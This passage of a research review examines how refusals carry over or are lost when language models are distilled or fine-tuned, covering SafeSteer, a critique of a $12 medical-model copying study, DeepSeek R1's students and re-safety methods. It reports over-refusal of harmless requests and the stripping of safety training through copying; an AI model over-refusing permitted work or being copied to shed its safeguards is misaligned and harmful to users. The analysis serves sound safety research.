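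General safety examples may also fail to cover the specific problem that arises. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learned behaviour that was acceptable in research tasks and then applied it where privacy mattered. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples didn't reliably prevent this, even when they outnumbered the task data four to one. Neither did adding the safety dataset from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*.

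Over-refusal depends heavily on the other data in the training mixture. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian Portuguese model whose refusal examples were expanded to 1,539 without adding general data. The general share of the mixture fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. The over-refusal test used only 34 prompts.

Harmless prompts that look like attacks seem to help most. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) paired each harmful training prompt with a harmless lookalike. On an 8-billion-parameter model, refusals of harmless lookalikes fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, while the harmful-answer rate on one attack set rose from 2.1% to 5.1% with the hardest training prompts. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) also got its best balance from equal numbers, using 1,200 safety examples and 1,200 aimed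 at over-refusal. A one-to-one ratio is a reasonable starting point, but a distiller should still measure how often the student answers harmful prompts and refuses harmless ones.

Leaving chat markers out of the training data is another way to protect refusals, but the student learns less from the teacher. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distillation with markers raised Gemma's instruction-following score from 22.4 to 30.2. Without markers, the student kept more of its refusals, but its score rose only to 23.6.

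### Copying refusals from Claude

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Self and Cross-Model Distillation for LLMs*, improved refusals in three student models with just 50 examples. They sent 510 harmful prompts to nine models, and Claude 3 Opus refused most often, 94.5% of the time. They kept a prompt only if GPT-4o had classed both Claude's answer and the student's original answer as safe. They then picked 50 of the remaining prompts at random and trained each student on Claude's answers for 50 epochs.

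They also trained each student on its own safe answers, rewritten to open with a standard phrase such as "I'm sorry". This is close to the own-answers control described earlier. The table gives refusal rates in per cent, with a range where the researchers tried three phrases.

| Student | Before | Own answers, new opening | Claude's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.7 | 86.7–88.4 | 92.9 |
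| Vicuna-13B | 87.6 | 86.7–88.6 | 92.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 85.5 | 89.8–91.0 | 92.7 |

Llama made most of its gain without Claude. The teacher's text seems to have mattered much more for the two Vicuna students.

The 510 test prompts appear to include the 50 used for training. This overlap can't explain the improvement, because the accept rule selected only prompts that the student already handled safely. The improvement must have come from the other 460 prompts. Those came from the same collection, so the test provides little evidence about unfamiliar topics. It also included no set of harmless prompts, so some of the improvement may be over-refusal.

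Llama refused more often after training on Claude's answers, even though more of its refusals were long, which complicates the case against long refusals. Plain refusals fell from 341 to 127, while refusals followed by analysis or advice rose from 95 to 346. After training, about nine in ten of its answers opened with "I apologize". A long answer may be safer to learn from if it declines at the start, unlike o1-mini's answer about Hitler, which never clearly declined.

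### SafeSteer

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, did without an outside teacher. Their teacher is the starting model itself, steered to refuse:

1. The researchers steer the model along its refusal direction at one layer, which makes it refuse almost everything, including harmless requests.
2. They have it answer 160 harmless prompts and compare its token probabilities with those of the unsteered model. At each position, the 200 tokens whose log-probability rises most get a vote, and the 50 tokens with the most votes become the "safety tokens".
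3. The student writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful prompts.
4. At each position in those answers, training adjusts the student's probabilities for the 50 safety tokens, using the steered model's probabilities as a guide.

With S as the set of safety tokens, p as the student's probability for a token and q as the steered model's, the loss at each position is

Σ p(v) log[p(v) / q(v)], for v in S.

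Because S holds only 50 tokens, each term of the loss is lowest when p = q/e, or about 37% of q, so the loss doesn't pull the student all the way to the steered model's extreme refusals. If S held the whole vocabulary, the loss would be lowest when the two models matched exactly. Using the loss on the whole vocabulary did more damage to maths and coding, lowering the average score of one Llama student from 44.9 to 41.1.

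The next table averages harmful-answer rates over seven safety tests and scores over five tests of general ability.

| Starting model | Harmful answers, before and after | General ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9%, 0.9% | 71.7, 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6%, 1.5% | 68.9, 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3%, 4.1% | 63.6, 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8%, 3.5% | 63.6, 63.2 |

SafeSteer worked well on the Qwen models but hardly changed Llama-3-8B. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on an equal mix of safety and helpfulness preferences, which raised Llama-3-8B's harmful-answer rate to 15.8%. None of the 12 tests measures over-refusal. This omission is important when the teacher also refuses harmless requests.

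SafeSteer needs the weights of a starting model that already refuses, so it can't teach refusals to a raw model. It doesn't need the weights of the model being copied, so a distiller who has only a teacher's text could try it on the student after copying. But the paper tested SafeSteer only on models as their developers had released them, so it doesn't show whether the method can restore refusals lost in copying. If copying had damaged the student's refusal direction, SafeSteer's steered teacher might be damaged too.

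### Why the results differ

The four main experiments differ in almost every choice a distiller makes.

| Source of the safe answers | Starting models | Screening | Harmful prompts used | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Safety-trained | None | 28,190, with no ordinary data | Two of three students less safe |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Raw | By hand | 100 to 2,000, with 20,000 ordinary prompts | Safer, with over-refusal at high doses |
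| Claude 3 Opus | Already refusing | Teacher and student both safe | 50 | 5 to 8 points more refusals |
| Steered copy of the student | Safety-trained | None | 100 | 0.2 to 3.1 points fewer harmful answers |

The starting model probably explains much of the gap between the o1-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo results. A raw model has no trained refusals to lose, so a few hundred examples can only help. The o1-mini students also trained on far more answers, about 56,000 counting repeats, compared with 2,500 for the Claude students. More training gives a student more chance to lose what it had already learned. The o1-mini students were also given the hardest test, which was mostly in languages missing from their training data.

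Methods also differ in who writes the training answers. SafeSteer corrects answers written by the student, so it addresses the student's own mistakes, which may never appear in a teacher's answers. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using the same raw 1.7-billion-parameter student and the same teacher, a model whose developers had built safety into its pretraining. Right after training, the harmful-answer rate was 0.3% for the student trained on the teacher's answers and 0.2% for the one whose own answers the teacher corrected. Fine-tuning both students on school maths problems raised the rates to 15.5% and 5.2%, respectively.

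The two students were also trained with different formulas for matching the teacher's probabilities, so who wrote the answers may not be the only cause. The teacher also mattered. When an ordinary safety-trained model corrected the student's answers, the rate rose from 1.8% to 15.8% after the same maths training.

Both approaches in that experiment require the teacher's token probabilities, which a company distilling its own model will have. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial version of the idea, in which the developer trained one teacher for capability and another for safety and had both correct the student's own answers. Whatever the method, a single safety test straight after distillation isn't enough if others will fine-tune the student. Shang and colleagues' two students looked equally safe at that stage, and a difference in safety appeared only after a round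 of harmless maths training.

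## Medicine: one copied clinical model, examined table by table

Jahan and Sun claim that anyone with query access can copy a medical model's skills for about $12 without copying its safety. In their December 2025 experiment, the copy (the student) gave harmful answers to 43 of 50 dangerous medical prompts, compared with 33 for its teacher and 23 for its starting model. The student's increase over its starting model holds up when their figures are checked, but the evidence that the teacher was safe and that the student learned the teacher's skills is much weaker.

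### Making the copy

The teacher was Meditron-7B, a medical model from EPFL. Jahan and Sun sent it 48,000 questions from four public collections of medical exam questions, research abstracts and patient records, with the temperature set to 0. They randomly chose 25,000 of the resulting question-answer pairs to train the student, LLaMA-3 8B with LoRA adapters of rank 8. Training made three passes over the data in batches of 16 and took 16 hours on one GPU.

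The $12 is an estimate based on commercial prices, and it's unclear whether it includes processor time. The queries and answers totaled 27.83 million tokens, so if the $12 covers only those, a million tokens cost about 43 cents. Copying a more expensive model would cost proportionately more. Meditron's weights are free to download, so the researchers were only simulating a closed service.

They call the method benign-only because the prompts were ordinary medical questions. They don't report counting refusals among the 25,000 answers or removing any. The "verifier filtering" mentioned in the abstract was used only to screen prompts for a later safety test, not the training data.

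### Fifty dangerous prompts

Jahan and Sun wrote 50 prompts covering ten kinds of medical misuse, such as forged prescriptions, fake treatments and self-harm. The Llama Guard classifier labelled each model's answers as safe or unsafe. The paper gives no significance tests, but it reports how often each pair of models received different verdicts, which is enough to compute the exact McNemar test.

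Say that only the student's answer was harmful on b prompts, and only the teacher's on c. The verdicts differ on 10 prompts, and the totals differ by 43 − 33 = 10, so

b + c = 10 and b − c = 10.

Therefore b is 10 and c is 0, meaning every disagreement went against the student. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would have a probability of 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.002. The same calculation works for the other pairs.

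| Pair | Verdicts differ | Only the first harmful | Only the second harmful | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student and teacher | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Student and starting model | 22 | 21 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Teacher and starting model | 16 | 13 | 3 | 0.02 |

The teacher was itself less safe than the starting model on these prompts. The student gave a harmful answer to every prompt on which the teacher did. The student's and teacher's verdicts matched on 40 of the 50 prompts, compared with only 34 for the teacher and the starting model. Jahan and Sun nevertheless write that the student differs more from both the teacher and the starting model than those two differ from each other.

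Calculated from harmful-answer rates, the inheritance score is (86 − 46) / (66 − 46), or 2. The student moved in the teacher's direction and went twice as far, so part of its rise could be imitation of a permissive teacher.

Jahan and Sun also trained with several seeds and state that the safety failures persisted, but the only figures they give for those runs measure text similarity.

The paper's breakdown by type of harm is contradictory. The text gives the student's harmful-answer rates as 80% to 94% across the categories, but the chart's caption mentions 100%. A rate of 94% would also need at least 16 prompts in one category, and the categories average five.

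### Refusals that the judge marked as harmful

Jahan and Sun also report how often each model gave a substantive answer instead of abstaining. The teacher gave one on 14% of the prompts, yet the judge marked 66% of its answers as harmful. The table converts the percentages to counts.

| Model | Substantive answers | Refusals | Harmful verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 7 | 43 | 33 |
| Starting model | 39 | 11 | 23 |
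| Student | 47 | 3 | 43 |

Even if all 7 of the teacher's substantive answers were harmful, 26 harmful verdicts would still be on answers the study counted as refusals, so either the judge or the refusal count must be badly wrong.

If the refusals were real and the judge was wrong to flag them, the teacher gave at most 7 harmful answers, and the student failed to inherit a strong habit of refusing. But if the judge was right, the teacher rarely refused in any useful sense, and there was little safety to inherit. The inheritance score shows the same conflict. Calculated from refusal rates, it is (6 − 22) / (86 − 22), or −0.25, so the student moved away from its teacher.

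One published answer shows how this confusion could arise. When the researchers asked how someone could fake a heart attack to get into hospital, the teacher replied that this was possible but unethical and inadvisable. It neither declined nor explained how to do it. One reader might count that as a refusal and another as a weak answer, and Jahan and Sun don't explain how they told the two apart. Someone would have to read the teacher's 50 answers to settle the question.

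### A teacher with no documented safety training

Jahan and Sun describe their teacher as safety-aligned, and say that medical models of this kind go through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developers' documents don't support this. EPFL's *Model Card for Meditron-7B-v1.0* calls the teacher a foundation model "without finetuning or instruction-tuning". EPFL continued pretraining the base Llama-2-7B on medical papers, abstracts and clinical guidelines, with about 1% general text.

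The accompanying paper, *MEDITRON-70B* (Hernández Cano, Romanou and colleagues, 2023), describes later fine-tuning of separate copies on each medical test's training questions, but only to measure accuracy. It doesn't describe training any of them to refuse. Both documents warn that the model is "not yet adapted" to deliver medical knowledge safely, and advise against medical use without much more alignment work.

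The teacher was therefore very probably a raw model. A raw model trained on thousands of clinical guidelines may well follow a dangerous question with a paragraph of cautions, which could account for many of its supposed refusals.

The starting model was probably raw too. Jahan and Sun call it "base" and "untuned" and give its name without the "Instruct" label. If so, nobody had trained either model to refuse. The experiment would then show that a raw model trained on 25,000 questions and answers also answers harmful questions, not that a model lost its safety training.

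The student gave a harmful answer on 21 prompts where the starting model didn't. Greater willingness to answer can explain at most 11 of these, because the starting model abstained on only 11 prompts in all. On the other 10 or more, the starting model had given a substantive answer that the judge considered safe, so the content of the answers must also have become worse.

### Five thousand generated prompts

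For a larger test, Jahan and Sun used Vicuna-13B, an open chat model, to reword each of their seed prompts about 100 times. They kept a rewording if either Llama Guard or LLaMA-3 8B classified it as harmful or as enabling a harmful act.

This rule is loose. If each of the four checks wrongly accepted 5% of harmless rewordings, and their errors were independent, about 19% of harmless rewordings (1 − 0.95⁴) would get through. Including these harmless prompts would probably lower all three models' harmful-answer rates.

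The student again did worst, giving harmful answers to 65.28% of the 5,000 prompts, compared with 48.88% for the teacher and 47.66% for the starting model. The gap between the teacher and the starting model was only 1.2 points here, down from 20 points on the handwritten prompts.

Five thousand prompts also provide less evidence than the number suggests, because a model that answers one wording of a request will often answer the others. With n prompts, m rewordings of each seed and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the test is worth about

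n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent prompts. If m is 100 and ρ is 0.3, that comes to 163. The standard error of the student's rate rises from 0.7 to 3.7 points. The student's 17.6-point increase over its starting model would still stand out, but a gap of 1.2 points would mean nothing.

### The hazard table

Jahan and Sun then sort the harmful answers by type, using Llama Guard's hazard categories. The percentages they print are wrong. They describe each one as a share of the model's harmful answers, but the row labelled "Total" gives the number of safe answers, which is 2,556 for the teacher, 1,736 for the student and 2,617 for the starting model. For the student, 65.28% of 5,000 answers were harmful, or 3,264, which leaves 1,736 safe ones.

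The table therefore divides harmful answers by safe ones. This inflates the student's percentages most, because the student has the fewest safe answers. The student's printed figure for specialised advice, 64.4%, contains another error because it divides the student's 1,685 answers by the starting model's total. Dividing by the student's own total gives 97.1%.

Dividing the printed counts by all 5,000 prompts gives rates that one can compare, shown here in per cent.

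| Type of harm | Student | Teacher | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised advice | 33.7 | 24.3 | 18.6 |
| Non-violent crime | 16.0 | 16.2 | 14.5 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 8.1 | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Violent crime | 3.6 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Weapons of mass harm | 3.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 |

The recalculated rates for non-violent crime are almost equal, although the printed rates, 46.0% for the student and 31.7% for the teacher, make the student look much worse. A large gap remains only for specialised advice.

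Even the counts are doubtful, because the categories don't add up to each model's total of harmful answers. The teacher's categories add up to 2,667, which is 223 too many, and the starting model's add up to 2,162, which is 221 too few. The student's are off by only one. Answers with several labels could explain a surplus but not a shortage. Omitted categories can't explain the shortage either, because the paper states that they had no cases. Since the two large errors nearly cancel, some of the starting model's answers may have been counted in the teacher's column.

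The student gave 881 more harmful answers than the starting model. By the printed counts, specialised advice accounted for 755 of the extra answers (86%). If all 221 missing answers also belonged to that category, its share would still be 61%.

False alarms are also most likely in this category, which Jahan and Sun describe as covering actionable instructions for medical and technical procedures, as well as dangerous ones. A student trained on medical answers would write more such text even if it had become no more willing to help with harm. Running the classifier on both models' answers to harmless exam questions would test for this. If it flagged the student's answers more often than the starting model's, part of the measured increase would be an error.

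### Whether any medical skill reached the student

Jahan and Sun claim that the student matched its teacher's medical reasoning, but they report no medical accuracy for any of the three models. Scoring the models would have been easy, because the exam questions they used have known correct answers. Instead, they measured how similar the models' texts were on new harmless questions, using BERTScore, which compares the meaning of individual tokens, and cosine similarity, which compares whole answers. A score of 1 is a perfect match on both measures.

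| Pair | BERTScore | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Student and teacher | 0.416 | 0.348 |
| Starting model and teacher | 0.495 | 0.320 |
| Student and starting model | 0.541 | 0.509 |

Training made the student's answers less similar to the teacher's by BERTScore, but slightly more similar by cosine similarity. Jahan and Sun cite a BERTScore of 0.5411 in their discussion as evidence that the student resembles its teacher, but their table lists that score for the comparison between the student and its starting model.

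The student's training loss fell from 1.79 to 0.15, so the typical probability it gave the teacher's next token rose from about 17% to 86%. Yet its answers to new questions only weakly resembled the teacher's. Memorisation could explain this gap, as could repetitive answers in the training text, because raw models running at temperature 0 often fall into loops, which are easy to predict.

The teacher may not have had much medical skill to copy. When Hernández Cano and colleagues tested the raw Meditron-7B on MedQA, an exam with five options per question, it scored 28.7%. Guessing would give 20%, and the Llama-2 model it was built from scored 29.1%. Across five medical tests, Meditron averaged 42.8% and Llama-2 38.6%, with nearly all of the gain coming from PubMedQA. The student, LLaMA-3 8B, is a newer model and may already have been better at medicine than its teacher.

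### Training size and the missing control

Jahan and Sun also trained students on smaller sets. On the 50 handwritten prompts, the harmful-answer rate was 76% after 5,000 pairs, 86% after 10,000 and 86% after the full 25,000. They conclude that more data makes a student less safe, but the rise is five prompts and stops at 10,000 pairs.

The researchers also compared data sources. A student trained on 1,000 PubMedQA questions gave harmful answers to 68% of the prompts, and one trained on more than 20,000 MedQA questions did so on 84%. The paper attributes the difference to the kind of data, but the MedQA student also had more than 20 times as many examples. The 68% may be the more interesting figure, since just 1,000 medical answers raised the rate by 22 percentage points.

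None of the students trained on human answers. Such a control would have needed no queries, because PubMedQA and MedMCQA, two of the four collections, come with written explanations that could have served as training answers.

An experiment in *RefusalGuard* (2026) offers a partial substitute. After ordinary LoRA training on MedQA, which contained only harmless medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to between 33% and 38% of prompts on three general safety tests. Meta had trained the model to refuse, and the paper describes the loss of refusals as substantial. If exam material alone can weaken a safety-trained model's refusals this much, a copier's choice of teacher may matter less than the decision to train on medicine at all.

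### Refusals after medical fine-tuning

Other studies, which didn't examine copying, have compared medical models with general ones from the same family. They give a rough idea of how widely the results of medical training vary. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, tested 15 models on MedHarm, a set of 1,100 dangerous medical requests. A GPT-5 judge assessed whether each answer contained any unsafe medical content and, separately, whether it gave concrete steps someone could follow. The table shows both rates in per cent.

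| Model | Unsafe answers | Answers with usable steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-Medical-Finetuned | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical | 61.2 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | 22.6 | 19.1 |

The medical versions of the same Llama model range from almost as safe as Meta's release to unsafe on most requests, so the training recipe seems to matter far more than the subject. The starting model could explain part of the spread. If UltraMedical's developers started from the raw Llama 3.1 instead of the Instruct version, the model had no trained refusals to lose, and its 61.2% would reflect that missing safety training.

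Li and colleagues' totals don't support their further claim that medical training makes unsafe answers more specific. Among UltraMedical's unsafe answers, 78% contained usable steps, compared with 94% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. UltraMedical gave many more dangerous instructions than the other two models because it gave many more unsafe answers.

A robotics study reached a different result for the UltraMedical models, finding them safer than their general counterparts. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, had language models control a simulated hospital robot and gave them 270 harmful commands, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. Seven of the 14 medical models tested were safer than their general counterparts, and the average fell by 3.4 points, which wasn't statistically significant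 (p = 0.451).

The two studies measure different behaviour. A MedHarm answer is free text, whereas the robot's controller must write a plan from a fixed list of actions. Across the Llama family, including the medical versions, models violated medical ethics on 81% of the robot commands on average, so their scores had more room to improve than to get worse. A medical model might also look safer because it had become worse at writing valid plans. Anyone checking a copied medical model should therefore test it on the kind of task it will do.

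*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test built on multi-turn conversations in Japanese, offers the clearest comparison between medical models and their originals, because its medical models came from known Qwen3 models. After medical training, the safety score (higher is safer) fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Two pairs from one developer can't show how common such losses are, but they do show that the losses aren't limited to small models.

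Starting from a safety-trained model does not guarantee medical safety either. *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment* (2025) concludes that the general safety training of four off-the-shelf models was insufficient for healthcare. The published examples supporting this cover only two prompts. The models tended to answer the milder one cautiously and comply with the more dangerous one. MedHarm provides broader support, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to a fifth of its requests before any medical training.

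### Choosing a medical safety test

A medical safety test, unlike a general one about bombs and fraud, has to include requests that a doctor, a student or a poisoner might all phrase in the same way. That is why about 40% of MedHarm's requests use a professional or forensic framing. Li and colleagues divided the full set of requests equally among ten categories, with 110 in each, so a category's rate is far more precise than one based on five prompts.

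The rate of unsafe answers varied by category. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of all requests but to 11.8% of those about illegal organ removal and anaesthesia. UltraMedical's rate in that category was 92.7%. Grok-4.3 answered unsafely 8.7% of the time overall and 75.5% of the time when requests presented chemical and biological weapons as medicine.

Jahan and Sun could have tested their student model on either of two older benchmarks written by other researchers. Nakao and Takemoto say that MedSafetyBench, from 2024, checks whether a model's text follows the American Medical Association's ethical principles, which they also used to score their robot. Li and colleagues consider CARES, a more recent test, closer to their own because it uses adversarial medical prompts.

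A tester also needs harmless medical prompts, because harmful ones can't show whether a model refuses safe requests. Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each of their 270 harmful commands as a safe one of similar length and structure. When they added a short reminder to behave responsibly, the 4-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, refused 96.3% of the safe commands, up from 7.0%.

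Filters have a similar problem. Li and colleagues tested four on MedHarm and on 1,000 harmless exam questions. Llama-Guard-3-1B blocked 98.6% of the dangerous requests and 7.4% of the harmless ones, while OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46.0% and 0.2%, respectively. Two of the four reported detection rates don't match the paper's counts. For example, the paper reports 98.5% for ShieldGemma, but it blocked 1,044 of 1,100 requests, which is 94.9%.

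Putting Llama Guard in front of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cut unsafe answers from 1.6% to 0.1%. But the score for safe and useful guidance fell from 96.2 to 1.3, because the filter blocked requests that the model had been redirecting well. In medicine, a person who asks about an overdose may need emergency advice, which a refusal alone doesn't provide. Tests of a copied medical model should therefore reward pointing people to help as well as declining.

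### Detecting and repairing an unsafe copy

Jahan and Sun propose DistillGuard++, a detector that would run behind a provider's interface. It would look for users whose prompts range unusually widely, track how often the model repeats the same refusal wording, and compare a suspected copy's answers with those of a safe teacher. It would also plant rare phrases or invented medical terms in the provider's answers and later look for them in the copy.

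The paper calls the system lightweight and effective but reports no test of it, so there is no detection rate, false-alarm rate or count of how many planted phrases survive training. Some of the design also fits the paper's own attack poorly. One warning sign would be many queries across several sensitive subjects, but the attack sent ordinary exam questions, which any service for medical students would also receive. The comparison with a safe teacher requires the teacher to be safe, and Meditron-7B probably wasn't.

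Someone who already has an unsafe medical model could also, in principle, make it safer without further training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes taking the refusal direction from the safety-trained model that existed before fine-tuning and writing it into the fine-tuned model's weights. This doesn't change how the model runs, but it requires a starting model that was trained to refuse. The method would therefore suit a copy built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but not one built on a raw model, as Jahan and Sun's student probably was.

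## Reasoning models: refusals and skills passed on through reasoning traces

A reasoning model writes a trace before it answers, so a student trained on traces as well as answers has much more of the teacher's behaviour to imitate. In the best-known example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 samples from its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek openly distilled its own model, so nobody disputes that distillation took place.

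The teacher had safety training that the students apparently lacked. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) reports that DeepSeek put R1 through a late stage of reinforcement learning with a safety reward model that it had trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek documents no such stage for the students, so their refusals presumably come from R1's outputs, their starting models, or both.

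### How often DeepSeek's students refuse

*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tested the six students and the Instruct version of each student's starting model. It used CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese-language benchmark that includes questions a model should refuse. The rejection rate is the share of these questions that the model refuses. The responsibility rate is how often the model also gives responsible guidance. This rate never exceeds the rejection rate in the results, so it seems to count only refusals that include such guidance. The harm rate is the share of answers with harmful content.

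On average, the students' rejection rate was 1.29 points lower than the Instruct models' (59.36% against 60.65%), and their responsibility rate was 4.93 points lower (50.65% against 55.58%). The gaps varied widely between models. Each table cell gives the Instruct model's rate and then the student's, in per cent.

| Model family and size | Rejection | Responsibility | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 59.0, 59.0 | 49.2, 47.1 | 15.8, 7.1 |
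| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 64.1, 60.5 | 62.2, 49.0 | 7.1, 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7, 59.4 | 44.7, 50.8 | 3.7, 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 63.9, 59.4 | 63.7, 50.5 | 0.0, 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 63.7, 62.9 | 63.3, 52.7 | 0.0, 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.5, 55.1 | 50.3, 53.8 | 6.9, 3.5 |

The percentages are consistent with a test of 463 questions. At that size, the difference between two independent rates near 60% has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so any single change in the rejection rate could be due to chance. The falls of 11 to 13 points in the responsibility rate are too large to dismiss as chance. The 32-billion-parameter student refused almost as often as its Instruct counterpart, but far fewer of its refusals included guidance.

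Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation generally degrades safety, even though the average harm rate in their tests fell from 5.58% to 3.13%, mostly because the smallest models improved. Harm rose only in the two Qwen models that had given no harmful answers before distillation. Afterwards, one gave six and the other gave four.

The change in refusals varied by topic. On questions about discrimination, all six students refused less often than the Instruct models, and the average refusal rate fell from 30% to 24%. On questions about violations of social values, the average rose from 83% to 85%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the Llama students improved because DeepSeek's samples gave them practice in Chinese. If so, part of the change reflects better Chinese rather than a difference in how the models handle risky questions.

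The Instruct models may also be the wrong comparison. Yamaguchi and colleagues list the starting models of two students as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, without the "Instruct" label. If those were base models, a student that refuses 60% of risky questions must have learned most of that behavior from R1, and the figures would be evidence of inherited refusals.

R1's own scores help here. Zhang and colleagues report one average for the six students and another for the students and R1 together, so R1's rejection rate is

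7 × 60.54 − 6 × 59.36 = 67.6%.

The same subtraction gives a responsibility rate of 67.2% and a harm rate below 1%. R1 was therefore more cautious than its students on these questions, with a refusal rate about 8 percentage points higher and a rate of responsible refusals about 17 points higher.

The same students gave harmful answers much more often on English tests. *ThinkSafe* measured harmful-answer rates on HarmBench of 67% for the 1.5-billion-parameter student, 57% for the 7-billion one and 52% for the 8-billion Llama student. On StrongReject, another set of harmful requests, the rates were 82%, 64% and 54%. The Chinese questions mostly invite offensive or politically risky statements, whereas the English sets ask for help with crimes and other harm. The Chinese results alone would therefore badly understate how often these models comply with harmful requests.

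### Refusals that depend on the first sentence

An ordinary chat model has to begin refusing or complying with its first words. A reasoning model could in principle weigh the request over many sentences before deciding. Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point at which the decision forms, using four open models:

1. They collected 1,946 harmful and borderline prompts from five benchmarks.
2. For each prompt, a model wrote five traces, and for each trace it wrote five final answers.
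3. A judge scored each answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance.
4. The researchers compared how much the scores varied across all the answers to a prompt with how much they varied once the trace was fixed.

Holding the trace fixed substantially reduced the variation in all four models, so whether the model would refuse was often still undecided when the trace began. The researchers then picked prompts that drew both refusals and full compliance, depending on the trace. They cut each trace after each successive sentence and had the model finish it ten times from each point.

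In DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter Llama student, the first sentence of the reasoning trace often determined whether the model refused or complied. For one request about identity theft, the model refused in all 15 completions when the opening sentence described someone else asking the question. When the opening sentence took up the problem as the model's own, the average compliance score was 0.98, although the two sentences had almost the same meaning. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about a safety policy, the outcome settled more gradually.

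The same openings had similar effects on DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student, with average scores of 0.13 and 1.00. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students inherited the association from R1. This is plausible, since a trace that solves a maths problem would normally begin by working on the problem, while a trace that ends in refusal might begin by commenting on the request. Llama and Qwen don't share starting weights, so subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation. But the researchers didn't test a student trained on a different teacher's traces, so the pattern could also be common to models that learn from long traces.

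The finding applies to prompts on which the student was already inconsistent, which the researchers chose for that reason. The opening may matter much less on a request that the student always refuses. Testers should still sample several traces per prompt and report how often the outcome changes, because a single attempt gives a refusal rate of either 0% or 100%, even if half of the openings the student might write lead to refusal.

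### Training students to refuse again

Researchers have tried to make DeepSeek's students safer by training them further on several kinds of examples. SafeChain uses traces and answers written by R1 itself. *STAR-1* (2025) fine-tuned five of the students on 1,000 examples whose traces reason through a safety policy. SafePath trains only the start of the trace, where it inserts a short reminder to think about safety. This approach makes sense if the first sentence often determines the outcome.

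*ThinkSafe* has the student write its own training examples. The researchers tell a frozen copy of the student that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. They keep the resulting trace and answer if Llama Guard classifies them as safe, and add the student's ordinary answers to harmless prompts. They then train the student on these examples without the instruction to refuse. The method assumes that the student can already produce a sound refusal when told to, which may not be true of a raw model.

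The next table shows results from *ThinkSafe* for two students, in per cent. The harmful-answer rate is the average over HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak. The over-refusal figures come from XSTest's safe prompts, and reasoning is the average score on four maths and science tests.

| Student | Training | Harmful answers | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | None | 57.9 | 1.2 | 69.2 |
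| Qwen 7B | SafeChain | 50.5 | 0.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 7B | STAR-1 | 49.9 | 2.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 7B | SafePath | 57.6 | 0.0 | 69.6 |
| Qwen 7B | ThinkSafe | 39.2 | 0.4 | 69.6 |
| Llama 8B | None | 52.0 | 0.4 | 67.7 |
| Llama 8B | SafeChain | 44.4 | 1.6 | 64.1 |
| Llama 8B | STAR-1 | 14.1 | 12.0 | 64.5 |
| Llama 8B | SafePath | 49.7 | 0.4 | 66.4 |
| Llama 8B | ThinkSafe | 24.9 | 1.6 | 67.6 |

ThinkSafe's method kept reasoning almost unchanged, but its safest 7-billion-parameter student still gave harmful answers to two in five prompts. STAR-1 did better on the Llama student, but the student lost three points on reasoning and refused more harmless prompts.

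SafeChain's weak results may come from how it selects examples. According to *ThinkSafe*, SafeChain samples five answers to each prompt and keeps the prompt only if a classifier marks all five as safe. A prompt that the model answers safely with probability a is therefore kept with probability a⁵, which is 59% when a is 0.9 and 3% when a is 0.5, so the rule discards most of the prompts on which the model needs training. When *ThinkSafe* applied the rule to Qwen3-8B's own answers, a score that averages harmful answers and over-refusal got slightly worse, from 19.6% to 21.3%. *ThinkSafe*'s own method lowered it to 4.5%.

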